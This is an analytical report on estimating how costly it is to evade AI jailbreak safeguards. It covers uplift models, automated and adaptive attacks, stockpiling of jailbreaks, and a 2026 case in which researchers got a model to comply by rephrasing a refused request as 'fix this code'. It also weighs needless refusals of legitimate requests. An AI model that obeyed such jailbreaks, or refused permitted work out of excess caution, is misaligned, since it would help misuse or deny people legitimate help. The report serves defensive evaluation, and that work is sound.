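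Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extension difficult, which is one reason they recommend continuing the tests for as long as the assistant is in use.

### The uplift model

The curves show how much effort evasion takes, but not whether that effort is enough to prevent harm. Sometimes this is obvious. For example, few people will bother to jailbreak the assistant if doing so takes more time than its answers save. For less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which applies the expected-harm formula to attackers sorted by how long they will keep trying.

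Let $n$ be the number of attempts in a year, $D$ the average damage from a successful one, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time $t$ that novices will spend. An attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds with probability $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ if there is no AI assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ if the assistant has no safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ if it has them. The expected harm per year without the assistant, and with the safeguarded one, is

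$$R_{\text{none}} = nD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = nD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The uplift is the difference:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Experts estimate $n$, $D$, $f$ and $p_{\text{none}}$, and use tests of the assistant's abilities to estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$. The red team's results then convert $p_{\text{pre}}$ into $p_{\text{post}}$. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes $Q$ harmful requests a day, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time it takes to get those $r$ requests past the safeguards. Then

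$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

For example, a novice who makes three requests a day makes 90 in 30 days. If getting those 90 past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 60 days as an unguarded user has after 30. (Evasion time varies between people, so the full model treats $E$ as a random quantity.)

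Here is an invented example in which the safeguards double the time everything takes:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 4 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.86% | 4.4% | 2.08% |

Each average weights the three success rates by the share of attackers, so the first is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%. The unguarded assistant adds 3.54 percentage points to the average chance of success and the safeguarded one adds 1.22, so the safeguards remove about 66% of the uplift. Attackers who will spend a year make up a tenth of the population but account for 41% of the remaining uplift.

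With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the remaining uplift would cause an expected $244 million of damage a year. A developer whose limit is $100 million could not release this assistant. With five attempts a year, the figure would be $61 million and the developer could release the assistant. The red team's work is the same in both cases and provides no evidence about the number of attempts.

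### Whether red-teamers outperform novices

The estimate is cautious only if the red team evades the safeguards at least as quickly as real novices would. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of jailbreaking, pay them a bonus for success, and replace those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors could not own shares in the developer, because shareholders would profit if the test cleared the assistant for release. A public bounty would bring in people who use other methods.

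This comparison is convincing for one red-teamer and one novice, but the assistant's users greatly outnumber the red team. If each person has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a week, ten red-teamers have about a 10% chance of finding one between them, while a thousand equally skilled users are almost certain to. Novices can then copy any jailbreak those users post.

Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem. Their red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for new jailbreaks, and has money to buy them. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. These measures help with jailbreaks that people publish or sell, but not with those that circulate in private groups.

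A red team also needs enough time. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting its members spend months searching for ways around the safeguards, since a novice might do the same. A two-week test before release reveals little about the attackers in the example who will spend a year trying.

### Attempts that affect one another

The uplift model treats attempts as independent. This assumption doesn't by itself affect the average number of successes. Twenty attempts with a 2.08% chance each produce 0.416 successes a year on average, even if they all succeed or fail together. The assumption does affect the pattern of harm. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 34% if the attempts are independent and only 2.08% if they succeed or fail together, but in the second case any success would mean 20 disasters at once.

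The average does change when one attacker's discovery helps the others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone publishes a universal jailbreak at the start of the year and it works all year. The average chance of success then rises from 2.08% to 2.78% (0.7 × 2.08% + 0.3 × 4.4%), and the safeguards remove 46% of the uplift instead of 66%.

The model also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. If releasing the assistant encourages more people to try, raising attempts from 20 to 30 a year, there are 0.624 successes a year instead of 0.172. The uplift is then 0.452, almost double the earlier 0.244.

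Clymer and colleagues say some of their assumptions are false, but a developer can make all of them cautious, for instance by using a high estimate of the number of attempts. They also warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

The model assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long evasion takes, which makes safeguards look too effective. If safeguards made everything take 12 times as long, a novice who spent a year would have only a 1% chance of success, compared with 5% for someone with no AI, so the assistant would appear to prevent attacks. A real novice would give up on the assistant and use other methods, so a developer should replace $p_{\text{post}}$ with $p_{\text{none}}$ wherever $p_{\text{none}}$ is higher.

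The method suits harms that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to apply when a few answers are enough to do serious damage, because the developer would have no time to react.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

To see how much time a developer has, Clymer and colleagues simulate the arrival of a universal jailbreak that makes all safeguards useless. They count a jailbreak as universal only if it converts any question, automatically or with trivial effort, into one that the assistant answers as fully as it would with no safeguards.

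The simulation spreads the start dates of attempts evenly over a period and releases the jailbreak on a chosen day. Each attacker's chance of success follows the safeguarded curve until that day, then the unguarded curve, starting from the progress already made. In the worked example, someone four months into an attempt has a 3% chance of success, which an unguarded user would reach in two months. Two months after the jailbreak appears, this person's chance is 6%. With the safeguards intact, reaching 6% would have taken four more months.

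Clymer and colleagues ran the simulation many times and averaged the results. Risk rose after the assistant's release, levelled off, then rose again when the jailbreak appeared, crossing the developer's limit three months later. In the safety case, the developer promises to fix a dangerous problem within a month of identifying it, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it has about two months to notice the jailbreak.

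The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs and is not a forecast. The delay exists because attempts take a long time, so a more capable assistant would shorten it. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which is doubtful if the jailbreak is widely reported.

Patching a jailbreak also doesn't remove the answers people have already saved. Someone who expects the jailbreak to stop working could ask every question in one afternoon and keep the answers for later, but the model is based on the assumption that novices gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day.

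### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two tests of safeguards against biological misuse. In the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. In the second, on a system released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the time needed to evade the safeguards had risen roughly fortyfold. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack.

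Other systems and subjects had much weaker protection. Davies reported that evading the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. He also said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

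The latest figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), which reports that Davies's team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This test involved hacking, so it doesn't show that biological safeguards weakened after the seven-hour test.

Search times like these also depend a lot on luck. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in every hour of searching, a single search that took seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. A developer would need many searches by different people to draw a reliable evasion-cost curve.

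Seven hours is less than one working day, so even a one-month attacker with an expert's skill would lose little time. Suppose a novice takes 11 times as long, or about half a month of full-time work. For the one-month attackers in the worked example, this has the same effect as doubling the time, because it leaves them half a month to use the assistant. But a universal jailbreak keeps working until someone blocks it, so attackers with more time lose that half month only once. Linear interpolation between the example's points gives success rates of 0.3%, about 5.3% and about 19%. The safeguards would then remove only 21% of the uplift, not 66%.

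Bans and patches can therefore matter more than a high initial barrier, because they force attackers to evade the safeguards repeatedly. If a developer blocks each universal jailbreak within days, the situation is much closer to the version of the example in which everything takes twice as long. The institute's hours measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but the uplift model also requires an estimate of how long the jailbreak lasts.

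### Dollars

Expert hours are a poor measure of effort when a program makes most of the attempts. The Star also describes the institute's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another AI system, which eventually produced a recipe for a lethal mixture. Money may be a better measure for this kind of attack.

FAR.AI used jailbreaks built from public components to estimate the cost of evading each model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which accompanied the tests, reports costs from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests found no universal jailbreak for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the higher figure estimates the minimum an attacker would have to spend on the same kind of search.

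Some novices, as Clymer and colleagues define them, could afford even $14,000, but they would have less than $16,000 left for equipment and materials, and they would need to build or obtain a similar toolkit. FAR.AI adds that its prices are based on a low-effort attacker and measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

Developers can search for jailbreaks on a scale no novice could afford. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, that compute would cost more than 23 times a novice's maximum budget. This makes it more plausible that the red team has better resources than any single attacker, though automated search can still miss attacks that a person would think of.

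### Natural text and computing power

Researchers who compare attack methods often measure effort by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) combines this count with a limit on how unnatural an attacker's text may look. This is one way to address the lack of a language-model equivalent to the limit on how much an attacker may change an image.

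They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary writing and computer code. For any eight tokens in a row, they then calculate the perplexity, which is higher when the pairs are rarer:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Here $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$ is the estimated chance that token $w_i$ follows the one before it. If every chance is one in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. A filter rejects any prompt containing a stretch with perplexity above 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary prompts.

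The filter effectively stopped two attacks that produce strings of gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to stay under the filter's threshold and tested them on ten small open models. The most successful one, PRS, puts the request in a fixed template and repeatedly swaps tokens, keeping the swaps that bring the model closer to complying. Its average success rate was 89% without the filter and 82% when it had to pass it. For GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose its swaps, the rates were 28% and 24%. Two attacks meant to produce fluent text averaged only 10% and 13%, with or without the filter.

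The limit therefore does little to hinder an attacker who reruns the search for text that passes the filter, though it is a big obstacle to one who pastes in an old string of gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues chose a simple word-pair model partly because attackers need little computing to check their text against it. Testing each candidate would take far more computing if the filter used the language model's own perplexity, and they worried that this would make the defence look stronger than it was.

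Ehghaghi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of cost. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not to stop every one. They estimate that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion operations to write 250 tokens. They then measure how much computing an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests:

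$$C_{50} = \min_k \left\{\bar{C}(k) : \hat{R}(k) \ge 0.5\right\}$$

In this formula, $\hat{R}(k)$ is the share of requests that succeed within $k$ tries, and $\bar{C}(k)$ is the average computing used per request by that point. The researchers allowed up to ten tries. They compared an attack that uses ready-made templates, one in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, and GCG. These are some of the results, in trillions of operations:

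| Model | Templates | Rewriting | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | 52.4 | Never reached half | Never reached half |
| Tulu 3, after all training | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Never reached half |
| The same model with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

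The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much effort to attack with GCG as the smallest one, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker can choose the easiest method, so the smaller increase is the better guide to the model's robustness. Extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly harder to attack with templates but much easier to attack with GCG, whose success rate after ten tries rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in natural language.

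The computing needed to evade safeguards also varied by subject. For the model with extra safety training, template attacks needed about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime. An average over all subjects would hide the weaker protection against cybercrime.

These costs are too low to deter anyone. The GCG tests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At $1 an hour, that is at most about 5 cents per request. The measurements can rank attacks and models, but the difference between 1 cent and 5 would hardly matter to an attacker who can run GCG. For such small models, the skill needed to set up the attack is a bigger barrier than the cost of computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues left out attacks adapted to a particular defence, which might be even cheaper.

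Counting operations is even less useful for closed models, because outsiders generally can't find out how many operations the target performs. *Fair ASR* (2026) makes this objection and adds that a single total combines resources with different practical limits. It proposes comparing attacks by how many times they call the target model, but this count leaves out work done on other models. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, strings found by attacking a small open model also worked on a larger one for 15% of requests.

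Calls do have the advantage that a developer can see them and respond. Suppose an attack needs 200 calls and the developer bans an account after 20 suspicious ones. The attacker then needs ten accounts, nine of them replacements. At 15 hours per replacement, as in the earlier example, that adds 135 hours, even if the computing takes only a few minutes.

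## When to test against the strongest attacker

Estimates of attackers' numbers, skill and costs describe the recent past. An evaluator needs to test against the strongest attacker when those estimates could soon be wrong, or when one rare attacker matters more than all the common ones. Expert testing is expensive and can lead a developer to make its model refuse many legitimate requests, so the evaluator has reason to check whether either condition holds.

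### Shared jailbreaks

When an expert posts a working jailbreak, thousands of casual users can succeed as often as the expert does. In the earlier comparison of two safeguards, A let through 1% of casual attempts and 80% of skilled ones, while B let through 10% and 20%. When a skilled success did five times as much harm as a casual one ($h = 5$), A was better, allowing 500 units of harm a year compared with 1,100 for B.

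Now suppose that skilled methods spread to all the casual users at the start of the year. Their 10,000 attempts succeed as often as the 100 skilled ones, so harm rises to 8,000 + 400 = 8,400 units with A and 2,000 + 100 = 2,100 with B. If $s$ is the chance that this happens, the expected harm is

$$H_A = 500 + 7{,}900\,s \qquad\qquad H_B = 1{,}100 + 1{,}000\,s$$

The two are equal when $6{,}900\,s = 600$, or $s = 8.7\%$.

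| Chance that skilled methods spread | Expected harm with A | Expected harm with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 895 | 1,150 |
| 8.7% | 1,187 | 1,187 |
| 20% | 2,080 | 1,300 |
| 100% | 8,400 | 2,100 |

The same formula applies if $s$ is the share of the year during which a leaked jailbreak works. The 8.7% threshold is then 32 days. If the developer blocks every leaked jailbreak within a week, A remains better until the fifth leak of the year. If blocking takes two months, a single leak makes B better. This assumes that attempts arrive at a steady rate, though a well-publicised jailbreak would probably attract more of them.

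Most evidence on how quickly people share jailbreaks comes from 2023. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 109 days to move from Discord to the websites. Reddit is already public, so the 23-day average measures how long a jailbreak takes to reach another audience, not how long experts keep it to themselves.

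The time it takes to block a jailbreak varies just as much. Users of cybercrime forums complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week. But Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a released model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. A developer can update a separate classifier much more often. The 32-day threshold falls between these figures, so which safeguard is better could depend on how quickly the developer has blocked jailbreaks in the past.

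Publishing a jailbreak also helps the defence, because the developer can copy it too. If it stays in a private group, it doesn't make casual users more successful. Sharing is therefore less of a concern when the developer hosts the model and watches the forums. This doesn't apply to downloaded models, which the developer can't update.

Copying a jailbreak may also take some skill. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a finished prompt. Most people can paste a finished prompt, but fewer can write a working one from a description of the technique. Software can narrow this gap. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose among known jailbreaks. The algorithm tries several and shifts towards those that work best.

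An evaluator can measure how much skill it takes to copy a jailbreak by giving the red team's jailbreaks to people who have never written one. If these people succeed almost as often as the red team, the red team's success rate is a realistic forecast of how often casual users will succeed after a leak. If they mostly fail, and the developer usually blocks leaks within days, the population figure is probably safe to use.

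### Attackers who adapt

A sample of last month's attacks shows what people did against last month's safeguards. When a developer blocks those methods, some attackers will try others, and the sample will no longer represent what attackers do.

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly such a sample becomes outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, even though none of the people who wrote them were trying to beat this detector.

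Deliberately adapting attacks to a defence has a much larger effect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, many of which used fixed collections of old attack prompts. A developer can easily fit a defence to such a collection without making the defence any better against new attacks. Other tests used general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and didn't adjust them for the defence. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. An evaluator who relied only on that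 search would have judged some of the defences too favourably.

These results are weaker evidence of how many real attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that filters are still useful against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In addition, 10 of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. That is a different problem from a user seeking a forbidden answer, though the lesson about fixed tests applies to both.

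Creo and colleagues doubt that ordinary users adapt much. In WildChat, users' messages did not become noticeably more complex or toxic over time, even after the models' replies became less toxic. They conclude that there is no escalating arms race between users and developers. Professional attackers do adapt, according to Davies, whose team responded with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

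Both accounts can be true, because they describe different people. People can also change their prompts without making them more complex. The jailbreaks Piet and colleagues collected changed enough to get past an old detector. Creo and colleagues themselves call the situation fragile, since laypeople could start copying methods that researchers develop.

A developer can find out whether its attackers are adapting by running an unchanged copy of an old detector on each month's traffic and having people check a sample of what it lets through. If the detector misses more attacks each month, the developer can't use last month's sample to predict the effect of a new safeguard, and should have experts attack that safeguard with full knowledge of how it works.

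Adaptive testing is most important for safeguards that respond at once, including most filters and refusals, because an attacker who learns immediately that a message was blocked can change it and try again. An attacker who loses an account a week later has much less information to work with.

### Jailbreaks held in reserve

The attacks that developers see could also be weak because some attackers are saving their best ones. A blog post from July 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, describes when this would make sense. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. Models are also becoming more capable, so the same jailbreak may be worth more next year if it still works.

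In the post's model, an attacker waits $\Delta$ months and then uses the jailbreak. The chance that it still works halves every $h$ months, where $h$ is the jailbreak's half-life (not the harm multiplier from the two-safeguard example). The capabilities of AI models double every $\tau$ months, and each doubling adds one unit to what the attacker can gain. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is

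$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

Waiting a little longer adds value at a rate of $1/\tau$ per month, but it risks losing the value already built up, at a rate of $\frac{\ln 2}{h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$. The attacker should stop waiting when the two rates are equal, which gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau$$

or zero if this is negative.

For $\tau$, the post uses the doubling time of AI time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The post's figure was 4.3 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months, which gives these results:

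| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance that it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 83 months | 38% | 24.0 | 9.2 |

If a jailbreak's half-life is a year, an attacker who waits nearly 14 months to use it can expect to gain more than twice as much as one who attacks today, despite a 55% chance of ending up with nothing. Waiting makes sense only if the half-life is longer than $\tau \ln 2$, or about two and a half months. The jailbreaks that forum users complained about lasted a week, so they aren't worth saving.

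The result depends far more on $h$ than on $\tau$. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time, $\tau$, never moved by more than 10%. A 10% change would alter the best delay by about 11 days. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of $h$, how long secret jailbreaks last. The post mentions a median lifetime of about five years for zero-days, software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker knows about them. But developers replace AI models every few months, so a jailbreak would have to work on many successive models to last that long. The last row of the table also assumes that an attacker would wait almost seven years, through 23 doublings, which is implausible.

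The model's main assumption is that attackers plan ahead. According to the post, it is reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as such groups do with software flaws, but the post gives no direct evidence. The suspected state-backed groups that Anthropic caught were using the AI models available at the time. But a group that was waiting to use its jailbreaks wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records, so the absence of such groups there is very weak evidence against stockpiling.

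Most criminals have good reasons not to wait. They may need money now, or expect someone else to find the same jailbreak. If an attacker values money a year from now at half of what it is worth today, the best delay for a jailbreak with a one-year half-life falls from 13.7 months to 5.1. The model also assumes that a jailbreak can be used only once, but an attacker who can use one on a few valuable targets without exposing it could profit now and still have it later.

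The post also argues that some people who could write excellent jailbreaks may not bother, because current models are too weak to help them. They would start when a model became useful enough. This seems more likely than widespread stockpiling, since it only requires experts to ignore tools that don't help them. It also means that the attackers measured on one model could be a poor guide to those a much stronger model will attract.

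A developer can test whether attackers would gain by waiting to use a jailbreak by trying old jailbreaks on each new model. The test should use jailbreaks that the developer hasn't trained the new model to resist, because the developer couldn't have trained it to resist a secret one either. If 60% of the jailbreaks from six months earlier still work, jailbreaks have a half-life of about eight months, which is also the best delay. If only 10% still work, the half-life is under two months and a strategic attacker would use a new jailbreak immediately. In either case, a model with much greater capabilities than its predecessor needs expert testing, because it may attract expert attackers who had no interest in the old one.

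### Automated attackers

After a jailbreak leaks and people start copying it, the developer can block it. An AI agent that finds jailbreaks is harder to stop because it can look for another one when the first is blocked. The agent's user may need no more skill than someone who pastes prompts from a forum.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as attackers. Each received written instructions and then tried, without further help, to persuade nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests. For 68 of the requests, at least one attempt got an answer with the highest harm score.

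That 97% success rate is a worst-case figure because it counts the best result from 36 pairs of models. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one top-scoring answer for 63 of the requests, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only two. The best attacking model succeeded on 63 requests and the worst on nine. An unskilled person in 2025 could therefore have got expert-like results by choosing a good attacking model and a weak target, but would have got almost nothing from the best-protected target.

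*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that evades the strongest safeguards companies had deployed. Safeguards of this kind had survived thousands of hours of attacks by people. The automated attack needs no access to the model's internals, and the only feedback it gets is whether the safeguard flagged each attempt.

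AI agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against one open safety model, the new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of requests the agents hadn't practised on, while no existing method exceeded 50%. The agents had access to the target's internal parameters, which outsiders can't access in closed models.

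Specialists ran both of the 2026 projects, so the results show what experts can automate, but not yet what a beginner could do with the software. The UK AI Security Institute's search times were about seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026. These times are too close, and the systems too different, to show that the boundary point method changed much, although CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find.

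Automated attackers also have weaknesses. A program that sends thousands of suspicious messages gives the developer thousands of chances to notice and ban the account. The models best able to attack others may refuse to do so. Developers can also run the same programs before release, which *Claudini* recommends as the minimum standard for testing a defence. These obstacles are smaller for someone who runs an open model at home and has a supply of stolen accounts.

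The most direct test is to recruit people with no jailbreaking experience, give each of them an agent and a small budget, and compare their success rate with the red team's. The break-even for sharing also applies here if $s$ is the share of casual attempts that use an agent as good as a skilled attacker, so B becomes the better safeguard once about 870 of the 10,000 casual attempts use such an agent. If the novices succeed nearly as often as the red team, dividing attackers by jailbreak skill is no longer useful, and the evaluator should use the red team's success rate for everyone with access to such an agent.

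### Harms where one success is too many

For most kinds of misuse, a developer can tolerate a few successes and learn from them, but not for a deliberate epidemic. If 50 people try to start one over a decade and each has a 1% chance of getting the help they need, the chance that at least one gets it is about 39% ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce each person's chance to about 0.02%.

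Sampling is an impractical way to show that attacks succeed less than 0.02% of the time. Even if every attempt failed, it would take around 15,000 attempts to be 95% confident of this, and the attempts would have to come from people like the real attackers. The practical alternative is to hire attackers who are better than any the developer expects, and see whether they fail.

Expert attackers usually succeed. A developer who required that no expert succeed before release could not have released any of the models that Davies's team tested.

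Long searches that find nothing aren't conclusive either. CNAS reports that by January 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. That is strong evidence about the methods people tried, but a month later the boundary point attack used a different method to get past safeguards that people had failed to break.

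This objection is a good reason not to treat the test as proof of robustness, but the test can still change what a developer does. UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which the companies could then fix. If experts keep getting through, the developer can't rely on refusals alone. It may need to remove dangerous capabilities from the model or limit them to users whose identity it has verified.

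Almost any harm can be made to sound catastrophic, so evaluators need a way to decide which harms justify testing against the strongest attacker. A reasonable check is to show specialists the answers the model gives without safeguards and ask whether these would help someone cause severe, irreversible harm that the person couldn't cause otherwise. Help with a dangerous pathogen might meet this test even if nobody has asked for it yet, while help with a scam email would not, even though scams are common and do a lot of damage.

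### Combining the two tests

These considerations suggest a rule for choosing among safeguards:

1. For any harm where one success would be intolerable, set a limit on the success of the strongest attacker, and reject every safeguard that exceeds it.
2. For the remaining safeguards, calculate expected harm twice, once with today's attacker population and once with the highest plausible value of $s$, the share of casual attempts that have expert methods.
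3. If one safeguard is better in both calculations, choose it. If the answer changes, estimate $s$ more carefully before choosing.

Two calculations are enough because the expected harm of each safeguard is a straight line in $s$. If one line is lower at both ends of the range, it is lower everywhere in between. If the highest plausible $s$ is 5%, A is better at both ends, so the developer can choose it without a precise estimate. If $s$ could plausibly reach 20%, B is better at the high end, and it becomes worth gathering evidence about leaks, patching times and agents.

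The limit in the first step should specify an amount of effort, because some expert will probably succeed eventually. For example, the developer could require that a team with full knowledge of the safeguards fail to find a universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours. The team should repeat the search after any major change to the model or its safeguards and whenever a much better attack method appears.

The rule also has to account for the harm of refusing legitimate requests. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million legitimate requests a year, and A refuses 0.1% of them while B refuses 1%. Choosing B means 90,000 more needless refusals a year. If 1,000 needless refusals are as bad as one unit of harm, B's extra refusals are equivalent to 90 units, and the break-even value of $s$ rises from 8.7% to 10%. If only 100 are as bad as one unit, the extra refusals are equivalent to 900 units, and the break-even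 value rises to about 22%.

A worst-case limit can force the developer to accept this tradeoff even if skilled methods never spread. If the limit on skilled success were 25%, A would fail the first step. The developer would then have to accept 90,000 extra refusals and 600 more units of ordinary harm each year to protect against a rare attacker. That might be sensible when the misuse involves pathogens, but it would not be when the misuse involves insults.

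Applying the stricter safeguard only to dangerous subjects greatly reduces the number of legitimate requests refused. If 1% of legitimate requests concern sensitive biology, using B for those and A for the rest adds 900 refusals instead of 90,000. It also avoids most of the additional ordinary harm under B, if casual attempts are mostly about other subjects. But all 900 refusals affect people asking about biology, many of whom may be students or scientists, and an attacker may be able to disguise the subject of a request. Even a company that targets its safeguards may choose to accept many false alarms. CNAS notes that Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests.

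Regular retraining can help a detector catch more jailbreaks without flagging more ordinary requests. When Piet and colleagues allowed their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests, it missed 4% of jailbreaks without retraining. Raising that limit to 1% reduced the misses to 2%. Retraining the detector every week on its own past decisions reduced them to 0.3%, with the limit still at 0.1%. With weekly retraining, raising the limit to 1% caught only about one more jailbreak per thousand.

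The jailbreaks in that data changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues warn that this kind of retraining fails against completely new attacks. A developer could therefore retrain often to deal with the attackers it already sees, and save the most restrictive settings for subjects where a new attack might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

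## Grading a discovered jailbreak: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer can plan for jailbreaks by estimating expected harm, but must still judge how serious each reported jailbreak is. In June 2026, a disagreement over one report took Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, offline for more than two weeks.

### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday, June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity, and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

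On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

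The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US had never used export controls to restrict an AI model. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

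### What the researchers did

Anthropic had privately sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

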